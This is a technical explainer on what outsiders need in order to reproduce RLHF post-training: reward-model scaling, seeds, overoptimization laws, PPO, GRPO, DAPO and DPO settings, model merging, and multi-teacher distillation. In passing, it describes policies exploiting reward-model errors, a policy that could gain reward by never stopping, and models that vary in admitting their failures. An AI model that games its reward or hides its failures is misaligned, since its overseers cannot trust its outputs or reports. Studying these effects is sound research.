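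Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged under the usual objective, but it can matter when a developer normalizes scores across prompts. Suppose two prompts have two answers each, scored 1.2 and 0.2 for both prompts. Subtracting the mean of all four scores and dividing by their standard deviation gives +1 and −1 for each prompt. If we add 10 to both scores for the second prompt, the same calculation gives −0.9 and −1.1 for the first prompt and +1.1 and +0.9 for the second. Both answers to the first prompt are now below average, both answers to the second are above average, and the gap between answers to the same prompt has shrunk from 2 to 0.2. Comparing each answer only with others to the same prompt would have removed the shift, so an outsider needs to know which method the developer used.

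Combining rewards causes similar problems. A developer might train one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, then use the lower score. Suppose answer A scores 1.2 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, and answer B scores 0.2 and 0.9. The lower scores are 0.5 and 0.2, so A wins. If the helpfulness model's scores were all 10 points higher, which would fit the preference data equally well, the lower scores would be 0.5 and 0.9, and B would win. The effect of a length penalty depends on the scale of the scores. If the developer subtracts 0.005 per token, 200 extra tokens cancel a one-point advantage. If the reward model's scores were twice as spread out, the same advantage would be two points, and those tokens would cancel only half of it.

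Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran into this when they wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or the minimum, which means nothing if each model has its own shift. They added a small penalty to the loss:

$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l))^2\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is a small positive number. The penalty pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero, so the pair in the example would end up near 0.5 and −0.5. An outsider who left out the penalty could match the developer's accuracy on every pair and still get a different reward.

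### Choices beyond the data

A reward model usually starts as a language model with a new output layer that returns a number. The choice of language model has lasting effects. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten public reward models ranked a fixed list of words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those based on Meta's Llama ranked words about achievement higher, and those based on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. In an earlier test of two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data, the one based on Llama gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom" and the one based on Gemma to variations of "Love".

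Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed as they added data, and the models became close at about 100,000 preference pairs. Reward models built from Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. One-word answers are a narrow test, but the researchers found the same contrast in the word probabilities of the original pretrained models, so it doesn't seem to be an artifact of reward training.

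The starting checkpoint also affects a reward model's skills. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from many checkpoints. On mathematics, those based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat those based on Llama models ten times as large. Results also differed between two checkpoints made by post-training the same Llama base in different ways. Documentation that says only "We started from Llama 3.1 8B" is therefore too vague, because it doesn't identify the exact checkpoint.

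The loss can also vary. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on post-training, describes a margin that Meta added for Llama 2, to use the strength of each preference:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

If annotators rated the two answers 5 and 2, the margin $m$ is 3. When the reward model's scores for those answers differ by 1, the loss is 2.13 with the margin and 0.31 without it, so training with the margin pushes the scores further apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less at larger scale. Reproducing the Llama 2 method would require the original ratings, and leaving out the margin would put the scores on a different scale.

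An outsider can't assume that a reward model was trained for only one pass through the data. One pass is the usual practice, to avoid overfitting, but eight of the 18 best reward models that Malik and colleagues listed were trained for two.

### The same data with another seed

Even with all these choices fixed, the random seed affects the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then trained five reward models with different seeds from each copy, making 25 per size.

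On held-out data from the same source, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they agreed with human labels on 71.4% of pairs of Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between models. For dialogue, agreement was 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

The differences appeared when the researchers used the reward models to select answers. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Given the same 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement, especially when the penalty for drifting from the original language model was weak. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more, so publishing the reward model's starting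 checkpoint removes some, but not all, of this variation.

A later test held even more constant across reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that shared one frozen copy of Gemma 2B and the same training data, with only the output layer trained separately for each. On four sets of test questions, the variance of their scores for the same answer averaged more than 4, a typical spread of about two points. A two-point gap between two answers corresponds to an 88% predicted chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred. A constant shift between models did not explain the spread.

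Averaging the scores of several reward models works better than using one. In best-of-$n$ tests on summaries, answers chosen by a single reward model of the largest size tested beat the untuned policy's answers 85.3% of the time, as judged by an even larger reward model. Averaging five models raised this to 87.3% when they had different training seeds and 90% when they had different pretraining seeds. But averaging can't correct mistakes that all the models share. After reinforcement learning against a group of dialogue reward models, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries also doubled in length.

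An outsider who trains a new reward model on the developer's published preference pairs should expect to end up with a policy that differs from the developer's, even if the new reward model's accuracy is within a percentage point of the reported figure.

### Overoptimization and the stopping point

A policy trained against a reward model improves for a while and then gets worse, although its reward keeps rising. This overoptimization occurs when the policy begins to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it without paying for human labels at every step. They replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimized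 policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold reward.

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. The gold reward peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. If $a=1$ and $b=0.2$ for best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d=2.5$, a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. At $d=5$ the gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using results up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

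Most of their experiments used no KL penalty. When they added one, it had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. Publishing the penalty's coefficient is therefore not enough to show where on the curve the released policy sits. Publishing the divergence is not enough either unless the method is also known, because reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ to get the same improvement. Training until the reward model's score levels off is a poor stopping rule, since that score can keep rising long after the answers have started to get worse.

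The best stopping point also depends on the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence allowed. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further optimization has little real information to draw on. More data helps slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested that range with a public 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the best gains well. For the smallest reward models, however, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. They tested best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled answers but didn't train a policy. Still, a developer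 who copies another's divergence limit with a tenth of the comparisons may well overshoot.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows the same rise and fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. When $\beta$ allowed the policy to drift far, its performance peaked after a quarter of the data and then declined. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, declined soonest. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem.

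The training statistics did not help locate the peak win rate. For DPO, neither the loss nor the share of pairs the policy ranked correctly was closely related to how often its summaries won. A developer therefore has to choose a checkpoint with a separate test, and that choice is part of the recipe. "One epoch of DPO" could describe a model trained well past its peak, so outsiders need to know the step at which training stopped, the divergence at that step, the test used to choose the checkpoint and how many checkpoints the developer compared.

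### Judges, rubrics and programs

A reward can come from a judge model instead of a network that outputs a single number. The developer gives the judge the prompt, the answer and a rubric, which is a written list of what a good answer should contain, and converts its verdict into a score. A generative reward model is similar, but the developer has trained it for the job, often to write an assessment before its verdict.

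Judges make the reward easier to read but add details to record. Suppose a rubric has three equally important items and an answer satisfies two. One developer may score that as 0.67 and another, who requires all three, as 0. Besides the details needed for a judge that labels preference pairs, the record should include the rubric, the code that extracts a score from the judge's text, and what that code does when it finds no score. It should also describe the judging procedure. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a language model to compare answers, they presented each pair in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority. Malik and colleagues prompted each judge in two ways, to choose the best of four answers or to rate them one at a time, and reported whichever worked better.

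A closed judge is a bigger obstacle to reproducing reinforcement learning than to reusing a preference dataset, whose labels are already saved. The policy generates new answers throughout training, and a rerun that diverges even slightly will produce answers that have no saved scores. Once the provider withdraws the judge, outsiders can still use the saved scores to study the original run, but they can't get rewards for the new answers from that judge.

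Narrow graders leave much of an answer's quality unmeasured. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the reward came from a classifier that checked whether the source text supported a summary. The policy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong. Programs that check a final answer have a similar limitation. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports 20 runs of one training procedure on a small Qwen model, with a reward that covered task success but not honesty about failure. The runs varied 3.9 times as much in how often the model disclosed its failures as in how many tasks it solved.

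Developers can also mix graders, matching each to the kind of prompt. RewardBench 2 is an example, although it is a test for reward models and not a training set. To build it, Malik and colleagues used programs to check whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". For factual questions, they kept a label only if two language models agreed on it. For safety, they wrote separate rubrics for different kinds of request, and for mathematics they took a majority vote and then checked every example by hand.

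Training with such a mixture also requires putting the scores on a common scale. If a program returns 0 or 1 and a reward model returns anything from −5 to 5, adding the two scores lets the reward model outweigh the program on most prompts. Dividing each score by its grader's standard deviation would give them more equal influence. If a paper lists the graders but omits the weights and scaling, outsiders can't reconstruct the reward.

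### Released reward models

A downloadable reward model settles many of these questions because its weights reflect the starting checkpoint, the seed, the margin and the number of epochs. The weights also fix the shift and scale of its scores, which the preference data leave open. Outsiders can score any answers and look for a preference for length or lists. If they also have the test pairs, they can check the claimed agreement with people.

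When a reward model's weights are public, outsiders can also ask questions the developer never considered. Christian and colleagues could compare ten reward models word by word because their weights were public. Public weights also matter for research on overoptimization. The gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from a private OpenAI model, so outsiders can't rerun them exactly. Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which anyone can download.

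Public benchmarks make released reward models easier to compare. RewardBench 2, published in 2025, has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five of them, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth tests whether the model treats equally good answers alike.

| Model | Type | Average | Mathematics | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Released reward model | 84.1 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
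| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hosted judge | 79.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Hosted judge | 76.5 | 74.9 | 41.9 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 70B | Released reward model | 76.1 | 69.9 | 41.9 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | Released reward model | 72.8 | 61.7 | 44.4 |

A small open-weight reward model had the best average, ahead of much larger hosted judges, though Gemini was clearly better at mathematics. Both the judges and the reward models now have newer versions, so the ranking may be out of date. It still shows that researchers could use an open reward model without accepting a weaker grader.

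A reward model with a high benchmark score can still be a poor choice for training a particular policy. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between average benchmark score and results in best-of-16 sampling. The pattern didn't hold for reinforcement learning, where they used each of 17 reward models to train the same Tülu 3 checkpoint with PPO. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results, provided they came from the same line of models as the policy and had been trained on similar prompts. Results dropped sharply with reward models from another line, including some of the highest scorers. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a good reward model to their own checkpoint, which is possible only if the recipe has been published.

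Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show mathematically why training can be slow even with an accurate reward model. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give them almost identical scores, which slows training. The spread of scores depends on both the policy and the reward model, so the same policy's answers may get widely spread scores from one reward model and nearly equal scores from another. An outsider who replaces a private reward model with a public one of equal accuracy may therefore get much slower training, and could wrongly conclude that the developer's method doesn't work.

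The reward model's weights don't include the steps that turn its raw scores into the rewards used in training. If the developer normalized the scores, limited extreme values, subtracted a length penalty or combined the model with other graders, outsiders need that code too. They also need the exact format in which the developer presented the prompt and answer to the reward model.

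## The training run: algorithm, settings, code and order of stages

If a developer's paper says only that the policy was trained with PPO, an outsider can't repeat the run, even with the developer's preference pairs, reward model and code for turning scores into rewards. PPO has more than a dozen settings, and two correct implementations can produce quite different models from the same rewards.

### How PPO uses a reward

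PPO repeats a loop of four steps.

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the program saves the probability of every token.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The program adds the score at the last token and subtracts the penalty for drift at every token.
3. A second network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. Comparing these estimates with the actual rewards gives each token an advantage, which is positive if things turned out better than expected.
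4. The program adjusts the policy so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. It often goes over the same batch several times before it collects new answers.

The advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=R_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at that token and $V_t$ is the value model's estimate. Here $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards (not the pretraining coefficient from InstructGPT), and $\lambda$ sets how far a surprise travels back through the answer. Take a summary of 53 tokens that surprises the value model only at the last one. With $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.95$, the first token receives $0.95^{52}$ of that surprise, or about 7%. With $\lambda=1$ it receives all of it.

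To keep the fourth step from changing the policy too much at once, PPO computes the ratio $\rho_t$ of each token's new probability to its saved one and maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen by 20% relative to the old policy, raising it further does not increase the objective.

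### Repeating OpenAI's summarization results

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, set out to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts. They had more material than most outsiders because OpenAI had released the human comparisons, code and a trained 1.3-billion-parameter model. They still listed 25 details. Some are findings about the data, but many are choices that an outsider could easily get wrong.

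| What Huang and colleagues did | An easy alternative | Its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped the last paragraph of posts over 512 tokens | Cutting at token 512 | The post breaks off in mid-sentence |
| Used separate tokens for padding and for the end of the text | Using one token for both, a common practice | The model may not learn to stop |
| Turned off dropout, which disables random parts of the network | Leaving it on | The same text gets different probabilities each time, so the drift penalty is unreliable |
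| Read the reward model's score at the end-of-text token | Reading it at another token | The score is meaningless and nearly always negative |
| Did not rescale rewards within each batch by their spread | Rescaling them, as earlier OpenAI code did | Summaries get shorter and win less often |

Huang and colleagues had to infer some of what OpenAI had done. OpenAI's 2020 project trained PPO on a million answers, but the dataset has only 116,722 training posts, so they made "an educated guess" that OpenAI had reshuffled and reused the posts. They also suspected that OpenAI had replaced the score of any unfinished summary with −1, because the released model's summaries always ended properly and within 48 tokens, and because of the procedure in OpenAI's 2019 work.

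The effect of giving unfinished summaries a score of −1 depends on the offset of the reward model's scores, which preference data do not determine. OpenAI shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, which makes −1 a poor score. If those summaries had averaged −5, an unfinished summary would have scored higher than most finished ones, and the policy could have raised its reward by never stopping.

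One formula in OpenAI's paper also seemed to contradict the code. For a network of width $d$, the paper gives the spread of the reward layer's initial weights as $1/(d+1)$, while the code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. Huang and colleagues call this a typo, but it may be only a difference in notation, because the paper's value could be the variance and the code's value the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. A reader without the code would have to guess which the paper meant, and at a width of 2,048 the two readings give standard deviations that differ by a factor of 45.

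The reproduction used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and four random seeds for each size. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also beat OpenAI's released checkpoint, but that checkpoint is smaller, so this is weaker evidence than a matched score would be. Stronger evidence is that results improved with model size, as OpenAI had reported. This was closer to a replication than to a rerun because it used new code, other base models, a changed learning rate and a language model as the judge.

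### GRPO, and a gap of 17 points

Many newer recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and every token of answer $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the rewards in the group. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to a maths problem, four of them right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so right answers get an advantage of 1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. Comparing answers within one prompt also removes the shifts in a reward model's scores. The rest of the objective resembles PPO's, with the same clipping and usually a penalty for drift.

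*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows how little the name "GRPO" specifies about a training run. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) after training Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model, with reinforcement learning. The DAPO team applied plain GRPO to the same model and got 30. They then made five cumulative changes.

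| Change | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalize answers gradually as they near the length limit | 41 |
| Average the loss over tokens instead of answers | 42 |
| Replace prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 |

The first change fixes a noisy reward. By default, the program penalized every answer that reached the length limit, including those with sound reasoning.

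Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 lets unlikely tokens gain more probability in an update. At 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the gradient that raises it, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. The policy had been settling on a few nearly identical answers, and the higher limit kept it exploring.

The gradual penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5.

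The method of averaging over tokens affects how much each answer counts. With one answer of 100 tokens and another of 1,000, averaging within each answer first gives both answers half the weight, so a token in the long answer counts a tenth as much as one in the short answer. Averaging over all 1,100 tokens counts every token equally, so the long answer gets ten elevenths of the weight. A single line of code determines which method is used, and a paper can easily leave it out.

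The last change matters because when every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing. The program therefore keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts whose answers received different rewards.

The final system beat DeepSeek's figure in half as many training steps, though each step now required generating more answers. The contributions of the individual changes are less certain. Adding them in a different order might have divided the gains differently, and the AIME has only 30 questions a year, so a gain of one or two points is less than one question. *DAPO* suggests that DeepSeek's paper may have left out critical details, but matching the score doesn't show what DeepSeek did, because it could have reached 47 with different methods.

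All these rewards came from a rule that checked whole-number answers to maths problems, so some of the changes would need adapting for preference tuning. A reward model rarely gives 16 answers exactly the same score, so filtering out groups with identical scores would remove almost nothing. A developer could instead discard groups whose scores differ only slightly, but would have to choose and report a threshold. The DAPO team also dropped the drift penalty, arguing that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point. With a learned reward, dropping the penalty would make the overoptimization described earlier more likely.

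### The settings of DPO

DPO needs fewer settings because it trains on a fixed file of pairs. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models on the same comparisons, with the SFT model as the reference. They used $\beta=0.05$, a peak learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ and 64 pairs per step, and made one pass over 92,858 pairs, or about 1,450 steps.

The learning rate sets the size of each step and usually changes during training. The run here followed a cosine schedule, in which the rate normally falls slowly at first and ends near zero. At step 725, the rate would still be about half its peak, whereas in a run planned for only 725 steps it would be almost zero. A developer who releases the checkpoint from step 725 therefore also has to report the planned length of the run.

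Small differences in the reference model add up over a long answer. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens and a total log-ratio of 10, the rejected answer has 50 tokens and a total log-ratio of 5, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The gap is 5 and the loss is 0.474. A different reference model might give each token of the preferred answer a 4% higher probability and the same probability to the rejected answer. The preferred answer's log-ratio would then fall by about 8, to about 2, and the gap would be about −3. The loss would rise to about 0.85, although the policy and the data haven't changed.

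A developer must say how the code handles length, because this can change which answer in a pair scores higher. Standard DPO adds up the log-ratios of an answer's tokens. Some developers divide each total by the number of tokens, partly so that long answers don't dominate. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens and a total of 10, while the rejected answer has 50 tokens and a total of 5. The preferred answer has the higher total, but the rejected answer has the higher average (0.10 versus 0.05). If the developer logs how often the policy ranks pairs correctly, this pair counts as correct only when the code uses totals.

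| Method | $\beta$ | Input to the logistic function | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Sum | 5 | 25 | almost 0 |
| Average | 0.1 | −0.005 | 0.696 |
| Average | 5 | −0.25 | 0.826 |

With sums and a $\beta$ of 5, this pair would have almost no loss, so the model would stop learning from it. With averages, the gaps are much smaller, so 5 is more reasonable. Averaging also divides each token's share of the correction by the length of its answer, so a token in the 50-token answer gets four times the correction of a token in the 200-token answer.

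DPO is not interchangeable with training a reward model, even with the same pairs in the same order. Huang and colleagues found that the policy's log-ratios, used as scores, agreed with the human labels on new pairs less often than the separate reward models did, at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. The log-ratios of preferred and rejected answers both generally fell during training, so a drop in the likelihood of preferred answers does not necessarily mean the code is broken.

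### The software that writes the answers

In reinforcement learning, the program that runs the policy also produces the training data, so its faults can become part of the training recipe. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives an example. On a shared computing cluster, urgent jobs and hardware failures interrupt answers. Restarting interrupted answers from scratch biases the training data toward short answers, which are more likely to finish before the next interruption. Suppose a policy writes answers of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens equally often, and each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an interruption. The short answers finish 90% of the time and the long ones 37%. If the program samples a new answer after each interruption until one finishes, 71% of the completed answers will be short. DeepSeek avoids this bias by saving every token as the policy writes it and resuming from the last saved token.

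Many systems save time by generating new answers while the training program is still updating the policy, so some answers come from an earlier version. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), answers may be one step old. The program weights each token by its probability under the newer version divided by its probability under the older one, and ignores tokens with a weight below 0.2 or above 5. Anyone repeating the run would need to know the permitted delay and both limits.

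The documentation should also state numerical precision. DeepSeek stored some of the weights of the policy, the teachers and the reference model in a compressed four-bit format during post-training. An outsider who loaded those models at full precision would get slightly different log-ratios. Such differences, and the small numerical variations that remain even with identical software, are partly why exact repetition is hard. *DAPO* warns that minor changes in the data or settings can grow into large differences over repeated updates.

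### Rounds, checkpoints and merged weights

A diagram with one arrow from SFT to DPO can leave out repeated rounds of training. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes Llama 3's post-training as six rounds. In each round, Meta trained a reward model, generated several answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring ones (rejection sampling). It fine-tuned on those answers and then applied DPO. The best models from one round seeded the next. Meta used the reward model only to filter answers, not as a target for reinforcement learning. An outsider who ran each stage once would follow the published sequence but complete only one of the six rounds.

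Order can matter because later training may undo earlier gains. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight base model, first on instruction following, then maths, then software engineering. They compared the result with three specialist models, each trained in one subject from the same SFT checkpoint. The sequentially trained model kept 98% of the instruction specialist's gain but only 57% of the maths specialist's, and its maths scores fell during the software stage. They tried only one order, so the experiment doesn't show how much another order would have helped.

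Developers also choose which checkpoint to carry forward. Two of Huang and colleagues' four PPO runs at the smallest size earned more reward, net of the drift penalty, than the others. But GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries from those two runs to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and the policy had begun to omit spaces between words. Choosing the run with the highest reward would therefore have meant choosing one of the worst. The DAPO team likewise found little correlation between the final training reward and accuracy on new problems. Several later runs can also start from the chosen checkpoint. NVIDIA reports that both the student and the teachers for Nemotron 3.5 Super came from the checkpoint after 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

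Sometimes the chosen model is an average of several models rather than a checkpoint from one run. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings at each reward-model, SFT or DPO stage. An outsider with complete logs of one run couldn't reproduce the released weights without the other models and their proportions in the average.

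"We merged the models" can also describe very different calculations. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the SFT checkpoint, 1.3 in a maths specialist and 1.0 in two other specialists. A plain average of the three specialists gives 1.1, which keeps a third of the maths specialist's change. Task arithmetic, another common method, adds up the specialists' changes, multiplies the sum by a chosen factor and adds the result to the SFT weight. With a factor of 1, this gives 1.3. When Ma and colleagues merged their three specialists, plain averaging kept an average of 33% of the specialists' gains and task arithmetic kept 86%.

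### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

In 2026 several developers adopted another way to combine specialists, multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). Lambert and Timbers trace it to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash in January, followed by DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Its basic form has three stages.

1. The developer makes an SFT checkpoint.
2. It trains separate copies of that checkpoint with reinforcement learning, one for each area, such as maths, coding or safety. These become the teachers, and their weights stay fixed from then on.
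3. A student, which also starts from the SFT checkpoint, writes its own answers. The program sends each answer to the teacher for that kind of prompt, which gives a probability for every token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In ordinary distillation, by contrast, the student imitates answers that the teacher wrote, and may never learn to recover from its own mistakes.

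The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence at each token:

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$, and $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the teacher gives each 0.5. The reverse KL is then 0.368, and the forward KL, which swaps the two models, is 0.511.

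A method that takes less compute uses only the token the student sampled, with $\log\pi_T-\log\pi_\theta$ as the advantage. In the example, the student samples the first token 90% of the time, and the advantage of −0.588 makes that token less likely. It samples the second token the other 10% of the time, with an advantage of +1.609. The average advantage is −0.368, the negative of the reverse KL, so the method is right on average but noisy at any one token.

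Most preference tuning now happens while the teacher models are being trained. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi used a judge model with detailed rubrics to reward helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek also replaced conventional reward models with rubrics, and trained the policy itself to judge answers. The student model learns the results through the teachers' probabilities.

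In Xiaomi's results, the transfer is uneven. On AIME 2025, the student scored 89.3 before distillation and 94.1 afterwards, slightly above its best teacher's 93.9. On a test of web research, it rose only from 42.5 to 45.4, against the teacher's 51.7. For creative writing, the best teacher was the student's own earlier checkpoint, and the score still fell from 90.1 to 86.2. The student can't have copied that drop from the teacher, which scored higher, so an outsider looking for the cause in the creative-writing preference data might find nothing.

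A reader can't identify the loss from the name "MOPD" alone. *Micius-Flash* (2026) and *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) use the name for different formulas, and *Motif 3* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) add further settings.

| Model | Teachers | Probabilities taken from the teacher | Other choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Several | The student's token | By default, adds a separate reward for the outcome, with weight $\alpha$ |
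| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten | Every token in the vocabulary | Gives each teacher its own weight |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | More than ten | The student's token | Two rounds, with 1,024 prompts per batch and one answer to each |
| Motif 3 | Seven | The student's token | No outcome reward and no drift penalty |
| M3OPD-Reasoner | Three per run | The teacher's most likely tokens | Limits the loss per token and skips unfinished answers |
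| Micius-Flash | Four | The teacher's top 32 tokens, with the rest lumped together | Uses forward KL |

DeepSeek used the whole vocabulary, more than 100,000 tokens, because it considers the lower-compute estimate noisy and often unstable. Ma and colleagues at Xiaomi and Peking University found the lower-compute estimate slightly better than one based on the teacher's top 64 tokens. These findings are compatible, because the models differed greatly in size and 64 tokens are not the whole vocabulary. But they mean that an outsider can't infer the missing choice from general good practice.

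### When the teachers are missing

Nobody else can rerun the final stage unless the developer publishes the teachers, because the student writes new answers during a rerun and saved results don't cover them. The same problem arises when a provider withdraws a hosted judge.

A stronger public model may not be a safe substitute for the original teacher. Ma and colleagues replaced their maths teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that was better at maths, and kept everything else the same. The student scored 45.6 on AIME 2025, against 51.5 with the original teacher and 45.4 before distillation. When the loss was based on the top 64 tokens, the student's score with the new teacher fell to 0.9. The new teacher's probabilities started much further from the student's, with a reverse KL of about 0.19 per token instead of 0.04. This was one teacher in one subject, but it suggests that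 teachers work best when they are trained from the student's own checkpoint, and outsiders can't find such teachers elsewhere.

The experiment also shows that an omitted detail can seem unimportant until another part of the setup changes. With the original teacher, the two versions of the loss gave nearly the same maths scores. With the outside teacher, one version left the student's AIME 2025 score about where it had started, while the other drastically lowered it.

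Ma and colleagues compared several ways to combine their specialists. In this table, 0 is the level of the SFT checkpoint and 1 is the level of the specialists. The last column lists what an outsider would need, besides the code and settings, to repeat the combining step.

| Method | Score | Needed for a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| MOPD | 0.94 | The SFT checkpoint, the prompts, the routing rule and all the teachers |
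| One reinforcement-learning run on all subjects | 0.88 | The SFT checkpoint, the prompts and the graders |
| Task arithmetic | 0.86 | The SFT checkpoint, all the teachers and the merging factors |
| Fine-tuning on the teachers' answers | 0.82 | The SFT checkpoint and a file of answers |
| Reinforcement learning on one subject after another | 0.78 | The SFT checkpoint, the prompts, the graders and the order |
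| Plain averaging | 0.33 | All the teachers |

The method with the best score requires some of the hardest materials to publish. Fine-tuning on the teachers' answers scored lower, but a developer could let outsiders rerun that step by releasing a text file, while keeping its teachers private.

Not every recent recipe uses MOPD. Lambert and Timbers describe GLM-5 as SFT followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agents, then for general use. The GLM-5 diagram shows distillation across stages, but Lambert and Timbers don't describe it as multi-teacher. Kimi K2.5 went from SFT on text to joint reinforcement learning on text and images. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft trained three specialists, fine-tuned one model on their answers and finished with more reinforcement learning. Recipes can also differ within a model family. Nemotron 3.5 Super had a two-part distillation stage, while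 Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had none.

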